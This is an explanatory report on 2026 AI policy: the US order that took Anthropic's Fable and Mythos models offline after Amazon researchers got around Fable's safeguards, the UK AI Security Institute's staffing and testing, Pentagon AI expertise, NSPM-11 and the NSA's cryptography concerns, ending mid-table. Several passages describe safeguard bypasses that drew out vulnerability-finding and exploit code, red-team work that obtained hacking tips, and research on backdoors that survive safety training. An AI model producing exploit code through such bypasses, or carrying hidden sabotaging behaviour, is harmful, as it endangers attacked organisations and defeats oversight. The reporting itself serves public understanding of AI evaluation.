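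Anthropic said the method had exposed no ability unique to Mythos. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws when given the same tasks. Every model Anthropic tried could produce the attack code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. Anthropic also distinguishes narrow bypasses, which unlock one kind of behavior, from universal bypasses, which unlock a wide range of behaviors. It says no tester had found a universal bypass of Fable.

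Some outside experts agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. A group of security researchers wrote to officials that Mythos-class models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that Amazon's report didn't demonstrate an unusual danger, but it doesn't show that the bypass was harmless. A small model's success on a task doesn't show what a much stronger model would do with a harder request. The NSA may have tried harder tasks. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests, but the government hasn't published the results. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but this is the company's account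 of a government finding. The public evidence favors Anthropic but doesn't settle how dangerous the bypass was.

### How the models came back

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by June 14. The next day they met at the Commerce Department with CAISSI researchers and members of Cairncross's staff, but the controls were still in place when the talks ended. According to the official who spoke to Axios, the company wanted to prove that it had already fixed the problem, but CAISSI and the NSA judged its changes inadequate, and it had to make more.

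The eventual fix was a better classifier, a small AI program that screens what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. On June 26 Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned to the public the next day.

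Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work with government testers, and computing power for the tests. CAISI has little money and could use this help, but accepting it would make CAISI more dependent on a company whose products it examines.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

While Fable was offline, Cairncross's office and the White House science office asked OpenAI to hold back its next model. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies that the government had approved.

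CAISI then tested the model, and OpenAI sent experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had approved the public release, which followed on July 9. Sam Altman had good reason to stay on good terms with the administration. He said OpenAI had made "many changes" after discussions with it and called the government's technical capabilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

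A White House official denied that the administration had given any approval, saying that such decisions "rest entirely with the companies". But Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) quotes Lutnick as having written a week earlier that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. After June 12, any developer knew that the Commerce Department might send it a letter if it refused a request.

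### The administration's defense

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the June 12 letter before a House committee in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he said that was CAISI's job. He also said that a letter informing a single company of a new license requirement, unlike a license application, needs no formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

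There is a reasonable case for the administration's order. A credible company had reported a hole in the safeguards of a model that Anthropic itself described as dangerous without them, and the NSA had confirmed it. Amodei had compared the dangers of his company's technology to a nuclear bomb, and Politico reported that officials were therefore baffled when he wouldn't pause the model. A pause can be reversed, but the damage from a successful attack on a bank or power company may be permanent. The government also lifted the controls within 18 days, once its agencies had accepted the repairs.

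The order's scope is harder to defend. Mythos 5 already had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners, so a hole in Fable's safeguards did not make it riskier. The earlier quarrel over foreign access better explains why the order covered Mythos 5. The legal basis is also doubtful. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter stretched powers never designed for publicly available AI systems and stood on "very shaky legal ground".

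### Did the government have too few experts?

A shortage of experts explains only part of what happened. The NSA could check Amazon's finding within about a day, and CAISI had staff who could test the model, study the fixes and reject the first ones.

Amazon found the bypass within two days of the release, after government testers had either missed it or thought it unimportant. More testers might have caught it, but not necessarily, since Britain's much larger institute had also examined Fable and Anthropic had doubled its safeguards team in the month before the launch.

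The shortage shows more clearly in the lack, in June, of an agreed standard for judging how serious a bypass is. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. A better-staffed CAISI could have written such a standard before the crisis. Policy also played a part. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that Trump had rescinded a Biden order under which the Commerce Department would have collected developers' safety test results.

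### Did the experts lack authority?

This explanation best fits the events of June 12, because Transformer found that CAISSI's tests had little effect on the decision. None of the officials Politico lists as taking part in the calls with Amodei came from CAISSI. Chris Fall, then the head of CAISSI, held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, after the models had gone offline.

Kessler's testimony is weak evidence to the contrary. He said that CAISSI is where such assessments are made, but he didn't say that it had finished one before the letter went out or that it had recommended the controls.

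Officials did listen to experts at the NSA, who reportedly told them that the bypass worked. CAISI had tested several other models, so it was well placed to answer the separate question of whether the bypass gave attackers anything they couldn't get from those models. No public account shows that anyone asked CAISI before the letter went out, and a larger staff would not have changed that.

The experts had more say afterwards. Anthropic had to satisfy CAISSI and the NSA before its models could return, and CAISSI tested GPT-5.6. But according to Transformer, it was still Bessent and Wiles who pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

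### Was it a political dispute?

Some officials distrusted Anthropic. "They screwed us," one told Axios. A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that a change of attitude might be enough to end the standoff. The company's dispute with the Pentagon was also unresolved. David Sacks, a Trump adviser who defended the order, had long accused Anthropic of exaggerating AI's dangers to win regulation that suited it.

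Sacks and a White House official both said that the Pentagon dispute had nothing to do with the export controls. The delay of GPT-5.6 gives their claim some support, because it affected OpenAI even though Altman was on good enough terms with Trump to sit beside him at the G7 summit that month. OpenAI still received only a request and had a limited release, while a legal order took Anthropic's models offline. But this difference doesn't prove bias, because OpenAI agreed to wait and hadn't yet launched its model.

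Politics probably explains why the order was so hasty and harsh better than it explains the concern behind it. Officials who distrusted Amodei had little reason to believe him when he said the bypass was minor. They might have been more willing to believe the government's own testers, so expertise might have changed the decision. The dispute also ended with a technical repair that government experts had checked, which would be odd if the concern had been a pretext.

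The order may make future testing harder. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that it could discourage AI developers from being open with the government, Nolan reported. CAISI would lose the most, because it needs developers' consent to access unreleased models.

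## Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) does much the same job as CAISI, but with far more people and money. Its job advertisement *Director AISI* (June 2026) lists about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical. The institute calls the latter the largest government technical team in the world working on AI safety and security. That may well be true of teams whose size is public, but intelligence agencies don't publish theirs. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, gives roughly 100 employees, which probably covers only the technical staff.

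The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, that AI was advancing faster than even they had expected. Sunak announced the institute that November. Its budget is now £66 million a year, or about $89 million. At Anthropic's average cost per employee, that would pay for about 70 people, with nothing left for computing.

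Several of the institute's first leaders came from the companies it tests. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer until September 2026, had led the governance team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, the former chief scientist, had run research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, as Irving recalls in *Why I joined AISI*. Others came from universities and the security services. Adam Beaumont, interim director until the summer of 2026, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency.

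### How the institute recruited

AISI is part of a ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so its staff are civil servants. By law, ministries must normally fill such jobs through fair and open competition. AI companies hire much faster, usually taking about a week from application to onboarding, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026).

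The commission, which regulates civil service hiring, can make exceptions. In 2024 it agreed to try a new kind of exception with AISI, called a class approval. The commission approves a type of job in advance and sets conditions for filling it, including technical and behavioral interviews. AISI can then appoint people who meet the conditions without asking about each one, as long as it reports the appointments afterwards. The pilot began with a few posts. The commission expanded it once it was satisfied with AISI's reporting, and later let other public bodies use the same method.

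The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 AISI recruits whom the ministry reported between April and October 2025. All had the pay or rank of a civil service director, whose salary starts at about £100,000. Seven were engineers or engineering managers. A software engineer at AISI can therefore earn as much as the head of a large policy department.

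AISI can also hire people whom most governments would have to turn away, because it accepts almost all nationalities for technical jobs and sponsors visas. Xander Davies, who leads one of its teams that simulate attacks, is a 25-year-old American who came to London after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. Policy and administrative staff must meet the usual civil service nationality rules.

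Security vetting limits what some foreign recruits can do. Not every job needs it, but the common level of clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level usually ten. A newly arrived American can test a chatbot's safeguards but may wait years to work with the most secret intelligence.

AISI has priority access to a public computing program worth more than £1.5 billion, which includes the national AI Research Resource. It shares the program's computers with other scientists.

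The last attraction is influence. In a 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, the AI Security Institute promised recruits "direct lines to No. 10", the prime minister's office. Leung also advised the prime minister until the end of September 2026.

Nobody can say how much each of these contributed, because AISI offered them together. Faster hiring alone probably doesn't explain why AISI outgrew CAISI, which can also hire outside the ordinary competitive process. More likely explanations are AISI's larger budget and its freedom to hire foreigners, whereas most US federal jobs are closed to non-citizens.

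### Who has left

AISI publishes no turnover rate, but most of the leaders it had at the start of 2026 have left or changed jobs. Its recruitment page now lists Irving and Yarin Gal, who was a research director, as former staff. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports that the institute appointed Henry de Zoete as director and Nate Burnikell as chief strategy officer in August. Both are longtime technology policy advisers, and neither comes from AI research. De Zoete helped set up the institute and has also founded a company.

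Leung gave up her two full-time posts a month later. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) attributes this to personal circumstances. She is now the institute's vice-chair and has a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution.

The institute had expected some of this. In June it advertised for a director and a chief research officer, who would lead the scientific work as the director's equal. The advertisement for the second post, *Chief Research Officer*, calls for a significant body of original research on frontier AI. Few people have that experience, and companies pay heavily for it.

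There is less evidence of AISI staff leaving for AI companies than the pay gap would suggest. Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser on AI risk, went to the Constellation Institute, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. Matt Clifford's move to a company is better documented, but he came from elsewhere in government. A former AI adviser to the prime minister, he took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency. In *AI safety and ARIA governance*, a 2026 letter to the AI minister, the chair of the House of Commons science committee called this a clear conflict of interest.

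All 15 of the senior appointments in 2025 were for 24 months, so most will end during 2027 unless the institute extends them or the holders win permanent posts. DSIT's *Appointments by exception since 4 July 2024* also describes short-term appointments to the institute for people with skills the civil service lacks. Short terms make it easier for researchers to try working in government, but they also mean AISI has to keep replacing people who know how its tests work.

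### What the team has found

AISI's broadest publication, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, found that models had surpassed expert baselines in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Models completed about half of AISI's apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. Its testers found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined, but this was becoming harder. It took them about ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later.

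These results don't directly show how much a model would help in a real attack. A model that beats experts on questions about laboratory work may still be little help to someone with no laboratory. AISI's 32-step simulated network attack, which would take a skilled person about 20 hours, is closer to what a criminal might do. By May 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much faster.

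In April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model. It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely. Few government bodies could have done this, because the work requires staff who already have the tests and know how to run them.

AISI also looks for weaknesses in safeguards and reports them to the developer, which tries to fix them. In the spring, Davies's team got OpenAI's newest chatbot to provide hacking tips after about six hours of work. Transformer found credits to AISI in the documents on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable. These credits are fairly good evidence that the testing is useful, since companies have no obvious reason to invent flaws in their own products. But the companies choose what to include, so the number of credits doesn't show how many problems AISI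 found or how many remain.

Across all its work, the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities before release, according to the ministry's annual report, cited in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

The AI Security Institute found that the hacking abilities of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, matched those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. CAISI put the same two models about six and eight months behind in overall ability. The results are reassuringly close, given that the two bodies measured different things.

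Some of the institute's work has little to do with testing particular products. Its researchers published a large study in Science on how chatbots change people's political opinions. Institutes in other countries and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use Inspect, the British institute's free software for running evaluations. The institute has also awarded more than £27 million to over 60 outside teams studying alignment, which means making AI systems behave as their developers intend. CAISI could not match these grants, which total more than three times its yearly allocation from Congress.

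### AISI and CAISSI compared

| | AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | More than 100, out of about 200 staff | Not published; probably a few dozen staff in all |
| Access to models | Voluntary, often before release; interrupted in September 2026 | Voluntary, before and after release |
| Money | £66 million a year (about $89 million), with another £120 million promised | $10 million a year, plus a $10 million loan spread over two years |
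| Legal power | Cannot demand a model or stop a release | Cannot demand a model or stop a release |
| Independence | Part of a ministry; publishes research but keeps many findings private | Part of the Commerce Department; officials halted most public reports in June 2026 |

AISI's own budget figure is almost six times the $15 million that CAISI has with the loan, as Transformer reported, and nearly nine times the $10 million from Congress alone. The Associated Press reported the second ratio as about eight, and may have used a slightly lower British figure or a different exchange rate.

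The New York Times sets £360 million of government backing for AISI beside CAISI's $10 million for one year. The first amount is about 48 times the second, but the gap in annual funding is much smaller because £360 million would last AISI about five and a half years at its current rate of spending.

Transformer also reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, which is harder to check. If Transformer counted all 200 people at AISI, CAISI has fewer than 67. If it used the New York Times figure of 100, CAISI has at most about 33.

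The funding gap may soon widen. In October 2026 the British government promised AISI an additional £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The annual increase depends on how many years the money has to cover.

AISI also seems to have more influence over its government than CAISSI has over its own. On November 29 AISI's directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, warning that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to control it, though they described themselves as "highly uncertain". The next day Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of senior MPs (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*) and had it published. He also told the committee that the institute had helped prompt his call for international rules. In Washington in June, by contrast, CAISSI's tests had little effect on the decision to take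 Anthropic's models offline.

### Access without legal power

AISI has a larger staff but still has no right to see a model. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the administration wanted to secure American systems first and could ask this "because they're American companies".

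Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. It was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The US administration dropped its request after 17 days. Developers could again share models with Britain before release, according to a Telegraph report cited in the Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

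The interruption was short, but hiring more researchers would not have prevented it. Britain has few frontier developers of its own to fall back on. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and recently signed a new research agreement with AISI, but it belongs to an American company.

Even when AISI has access, it may not see everything it needs. The institute says it has a privileged view of companies' development methods, but the New York Times reported that the institute's researchers receive no information about how the leading models are trained. Both could be true if companies discuss their safety plans with the institute but keep the details of training secret. Without those details, testers can find out what a model does but are less likely to learn why.

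Relying on developers' goodwill could also make the institute reluctant to criticize them, though there is no public evidence that it has softened a result. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, removed one obvious conflict of interest by selling his stake in Anthropic after he joined. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, so selling cost him a great deal.

Parliament could give AISI the power to demand models. In September, the science committee's chair asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still enough, but the government has not proposed replacing them. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham asks companies to be transparent and offers them AISI's help with independent evaluation. A British law would have limits, because an American company could respond by keeping a model out of Britain.

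The European Union has the legal powers that Britain lacks. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from developers, evaluate their models, order them to reduce serious risks and, if necessary, take a model off the European market. It can also fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office needs technical experts to use these powers well, but the EU's employment rules make such people hard to hire. The Commission planned in 2024 for a staff of about 140, but that included lawyers, economists and administrators. The office recruits many specialists on temporary contracts at standard EU pay, and they must normally be EU citizens, so it would struggle to hire someone like Davies. The powers also apply only to models that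 developers offer in Europe, and Anthropic at first made Mythos 5.1 available only to American organizations.

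## US defense and intelligence agencies

US defense and intelligence agencies employ many more scientists and engineers than CAISI or AISI. But as far as outsiders can tell, none of them trains its own frontier model, and few of their technical staff study the largest models. Most of their AI staff buy commercial models, adapt them to military tasks or oversee how the armed forces use them.

### Researchers, buyers and overseers

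The Pentagon's central AI office, the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), mainly buys and adapts AI. It merged four older bodies, including the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and the Defense Digital Service, and reached full strength in 2022, according to DefenseScoop. A February 2025 organization chart shows units for data platforms, acquisition, assurance and policy (CDAO, 2025). CDAO has launched GenAI.mil, which gives military staff and contractors access to generative AI tools, and is developing AI agents to help with targeting for the US command in the Pacific.

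The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays for research but does little of it in-house. It has about 220 government employees, including nearly 100 program managers, who usually stay three to five years. A program manager picks a problem, chooses universities and companies to work on it, and ends their funding if they make no progress. For the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, outside teams built systems that find and repair software flaws, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI provided access to their models. Program managers know enough to judge research, but DARPA would need a different kind of staff to test a frontier model itself.

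The armed services' laboratories employ working researchers. The Naval Research Laboratory has had an AI center since the early 1980s, and the Army and Air Force laboratories study subjects such as image recognition and teams of robots. Much of this work concerns small models that must run on a drone or a ship without a data center, so it is only partly useful for evaluating a chatbot that can write code for cyberattacks.

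The NSA set up its AI Security Center in 2023 to protect American AI systems from theft and attack. Its staff need to understand how models fail, but their main job is security.

The Energy Department's national laboratories have supercomputers and a long history of computing research. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia also have secret knowledge of nuclear weapons that AI developers lack. In 2025, the department's nuclear security agency helped Anthropic build a classifier that separates dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones. Private contractors run nearly all of these laboratories, so most of the researchers are not federal employees and the federal salary cap does not apply to them, though many have spent their careers on government work.

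| Body | Main AI work | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon AI office | Buying, adapting and overseeing AI | 10 authorized posts for responsible AI, three of them filled in February 2026 |
| DARPA | Choosing and funding outside research | About 220 government employees in all fields |
| Service laboratories | Military research and adaptation | About 3,000 at the Naval Research Laboratory, in all fields |
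| NSA AI Security Center | Protecting AI from theft and attack | Part of an agency based at Fort Meade, where tens of thousands work |
| Energy Department weapons laboratories | Scientific and nuclear research, some testing of models | More than 30,000, in all fields |

None of these figures is a count of AI researchers. The largest come from organizations where most people work on something else.

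### A workforce the Pentagon can't count

In 2023, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* that the Pentagon couldn't fully identify its AI experts or say which jobs required AI skills. The Pentagon therefore couldn't forecast how many more people it needed.

The problem was partly record keeping. The department had defined AI "work roles", sets of tasks and the skills they require, but had not marked those roles in its personnel databases. So a computer scientist who trains image recognition models could look the same in the records as one who maintains a payroll system. Nobody was responsible for finishing this work, and there was no timetable for it.

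In August 2024, the Pentagon told GAO that it would mark the roles by September 2026 and complete related steps by March 2027. It also said it needed more money. By September 2025, the department had sent no further information, and GAO still listed all three of its recommendations as open, one of them partly addressed. Even on its own schedule, the department would not know how much AI expertise it has until about nine years after making that expertise a strategic priority in 2018.

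The Pentagon may employ good AI researchers but record their skills badly, so the lack of a count doesn't prove that it has few. But a commander who needs someone to check a vendor's claims would have trouble finding them, and so would an official deciding whether to hire more.

In October 2026, GAO looked at a smaller group, the staff who oversee "responsible AI", the Pentagon's name for its efforts to make AI systems safe and lawful. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that the office had filled three of its 10 authorized posts as of February. The department then had 378 AI projects or uses, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, but individual services have their own reviewers, so the three did not have to check them all.

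The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including a generative AI toolkit, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the GAO audit. Four parts of the department told GAO that during this gap they had run into problems the council could have helped with. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out earlier recommendations on AI, which suggests that the department was not making good progress.

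### Departures from the AI office

DefenseScoop's *CDAO’s future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart* describes an exodus of senior leaders and technical employees from CDAO in 2025, citing current and former officials. The total number of departures is unclear. Spokespersons repeatedly declined to tell DefenseScoop how many of the office's staff had joined the government's deferred resignation program, which paid people through September 2025 if they agreed to leave.

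The whole department was shrinking. According to MeriTalk's report on another GAO audit, it approved about 53,200 applications under that program and hired about 59,500 fewer civilians in 2025 than in recent years. AI specialists were a small part of this, but a hiring freeze makes it hard to replace any who leave.

CDAO also lost rank. Its founders had intended an "empowered" office at the top of the department, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*, but in August 2025 the deputy secretary of defense placed it under the official in charge of research and engineering. CDAO (2025) presented the move as a way to speed up AI adoption, and closer ties to the department's researchers could help. The office had also abolished its chief technology officer post and the directorate beneath it, after reviews tied to the administration's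 cost cutting, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s AI office eliminates CTO directorate in pursuit of ‘efficiencies’*.

Margaret Palmieri, the office's first deputy chief, left that August. Its head, Douglas Matty, left in December, and his deputy, Andrew Mapes, filled in (DefenseScoop (2025)). Cameron Stanley now runs the office, which the Pentagon renamed the Super Intelligence Office in the fall of 2026.

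The public can see less of the office under its new name. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the office's website listed only Stanley and Mapes, while earlier versions had named other officials. The Pentagon would not say who was in charge of its best-known AI program, the Maven Smart System, which is Palantir's software for combining intelligence and directing operations. An unnamed source said the colonel appointed to run it had left and several other senior posts were empty. The new team may still be making appointments, but Maven's users have reason to want to know whom to contact when the system fails.

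### Borrowed officers and engineers

Agencies that can't hire experts full-time can bring them in part-time. In June 2025, the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit, Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI who was advising the startup Thinking Machines Lab. Each was expected to serve about 120 hours a year, for a combined total of about 480 hours, or roughly a quarter of one full-time job.

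In so little time, the executives can give advice but can't build anything or run tests. The arrangement also gives them access to the officials who decide what the Army needs. Palantir, Meta and OpenAI all had military business or were seeking it. The Army said it would keep the four executives away from contract decisions affecting their employers. Critics replied that an adviser can favor an employer long before there is a contract, for example by persuading the Army that it needs the kind of product the employer makes.

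The US Tech Force, announced in December 2025, is larger and full-time. It set out to recruit about 1,000 technologists, many early in their careers, for terms of up to two years across the government. Companies such as Oracle, Meta and Palantir can also lend employees and guarantee them their old jobs when they return, according to Government Executive's *Democrats question White House tech lead* (2026). The guarantee removes one of the main risks of joining the government. At a House hearing in January 2026, Representative Suhas Subramanyam asked how the administration could recruit technologists after firing so many in 2025. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, called the hiring and the firings "separate issues".

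A guaranteed job also creates a conflict of interest. The criminal law that restricts officials who own stock in a company also restricts those who have arranged to work for it later. A Meta engineer on loan would therefore have to stay out of specific decisions that affect Meta's finances. If applied strictly, the law keeps borrowed staff from evaluating the products they know best.

Some outside experts who come to the Pentagon on loan later take jobs there. Sonu Shankar, a cybersecurity executive, advised the Pentagon through a program called BOND before becoming the Pentagon's principal deputy chief information officer in August 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Sonu Shankar appointed as Pentagon principal deputy CIO*).

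Contracts bring in far more expertise than any of these programs. In the summer of 2025, CDAO awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, though actual spending may be much lower. Each maximum is 20 times what CAISI gets from Congress in a year. The money pays for company engineers to adapt their models to military work, and the engineers take most of what they have learned with them when the contract ends.

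### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's model Claude was already running on classified military networks when the Pentagon demanded new terms allowing "any lawful use" of the model. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

On February 27, 2026, Trump announced that the government would cancel its contract with Anthropic. Hegseth said the same day that he would declare the company a supply chain risk and bar anyone doing business with the military from doing business with it. The formal designation on March 5 was narrower, barring Anthropic's products only from the Pentagon and from defense contracts. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* argues that Hegseth's broader ban exceeded the Pentagon's authority, and notes that no other AI company, even in China, had faced an equivalent sanction. Anthropic challenged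 the designation in court, and the dispute was still unresolved in June.

The Pentagon had a serious argument. Congress and the president decide what the military may do, and voters can remove them, but nobody elected Anthropic. An officer also can't wait mid-operation for a supplier to decide whether a request breaks its rules. Anthropic replied that current models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person, and that surveillance law did not yet account for what AI can do with legally collected data. Companies can normally turn down work, and the Pentagon could buy from another supplier.

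Testers could measure how reliable a model is in a weapon. The Pentagon's office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation independently checks whether weapons perform as promised. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office's authorized civilian posts cut from 126 to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Staffing has since partly recovered. A strong test office could have given both sides evidence about which weapons, if any, Claude could safely control, but it could not have settled their dispute over surveillance, which was about law and values.

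Emil Michael, the under secretary of war, gave a different reason for the designation, saying that someone could subvert the loyalties of Anthropic's models, which might then sabotage an operation. The danger is real in principle. Researchers at Anthropic showed in 2024 that safety training can fail to remove hidden behavior deliberately trained into a model. But the same danger applies to every supplier, and the way to look for it is to inspect the model. Banning one company removes its model, but the Pentagon learns nothing about other suppliers' models by doing so.

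The Pentagon did not need to build its own model to replace Claude because it had other suppliers. It made an agreement with OpenAI, and the two later amended the terms. OpenAI said the amended terms prohibited the use of its models for domestic surveillance, but the Center for AI Safety reports that skeptics thought the wording was too vague to do so. The Pentagon showed that it could punish a developer, but it still needed another developer's model and had to negotiate with that company about domestic surveillance, too.

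### NSPM-11 and the off switch

On June 5, Trump signed a memorandum meant to prevent such dependence. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system that the military relies on. Suppliers also may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

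As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They can grant waivers of up to a year, for example for testing or urgent operations. The memorandum doesn't name Anthropic, but this part brings to mind the February dispute.

How far an agency can comply depends on where the model runs. If it runs on the company's servers, the company can cut off the agency's access in minutes. A contract can forbid that and impose penalties, but a court case would come too late to help a unit in combat.

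An agency can instead insist on a copy of the weights on government servers with no outside connection. The supplier then cannot switch the model off. But the copy falls behind as newer models appear, and it keeps any refusals the developer trained into it. If Claude refuses to help with a task, it will refuse on a military server too, unless someone retrains it. A small team with the weights, suitable data and enough chips could do that. The team would need people who understand how retraining can damage the model's other abilities and can test for it.

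Officials also need technical staff to use the right to approve changes well, because someone has to compare the old and new versions on the tasks that matter. A supplier might send a new version every few weeks. An official without technical staff could approve each one without checking it, which would make the rule meaningless, or delay them all and leave the military with worse models.

Replacing the model altogether is much harder. The memorandum allows agencies to develop AI internally where commercial products are inadequate, but building a frontier model would take thousands of chips and a large team of highly paid researchers. A freely downloadable model would be cheaper, but the leading ones are Chinese and some months behind the frontier, and the Pentagon is unlikely to want to depend on them.

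The memorandum addresses the shortage of experts by directing agencies to use their special hiring and pay powers. It also gave them 120 days, until October 3, to begin setting up a national security reserve of AI experts from outside the government. The NSA's AI Security Center is to work with willing companies on joint attack exercises, threat intelligence and staff vetting. The memorandum also calls for standard testing methods and a roadmap to secure computing facilities. But it provides no funding, and repeatedly makes its plans depend on what Congress provides.

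Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told Just Security that the memorandum was "a study in conflicting impulses", because the government wants as much commercial AI as possible but fears the limits suppliers build into it. A week after Trump signed the memorandum, the export order against Anthropic cut allied governments off from models they were using. The memorandum forbids suppliers from cutting off the United States in the same way.

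The memorandum also requires buying from several companies, which is the most practical protection for an agency with few experts. If one supplier withdraws or refuses a use, another can take over. This does not help if all the suppliers object to the same use or if their models share the same flaw.

### Cryptography and the NSA

The NSA is an exception to the dependence on outside experts, at least in its specialty of breaking foreign codes and protecting American ones. It has long had a reputation as the country's largest employer of mathematicians, and it can judge whether a mathematical attack on a code is serious without asking a company.

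Much of the encryption on the internet relies on problems that are easy to create but very hard to solve, such as finding which two large prime numbers were multiplied to produce a given number. Anyone who finds a shortcut may be able to read private messages or forge digital signatures. In the joint statement of December 5, published by Anthropic (2026), the two companies said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of this mathematics while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematical problems, and the companies said the public faced no immediate threat.

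The companies had taken the findings to the government. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that talks had been going on since the summer, and that the developers had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The NSA warned the public on December 2 and told organizations to move to the new standards. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned.

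The NSA also asked for a pause. The New York Times reported on December 3 that OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped some cryptography research at the agency's request. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News, added that Google's work had come to a near standstill in November and that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. VandeHei is less certain that all three complied. The joint statement says that the companies have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but it doesn't mention a pause or a request for one.

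According to Reuters' sources, the NSA is considering rules under which people in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography research, and the agency would get a first look at any significant finding. Reuters could not establish whether these would be legal requirements or who would enforce them.

The NSA's position differs from that of the Pentagon's AI office in most of the ways that matter for evaluating or directing a developer.

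| | Pentagon AI office | NSA |
|---|---|---|
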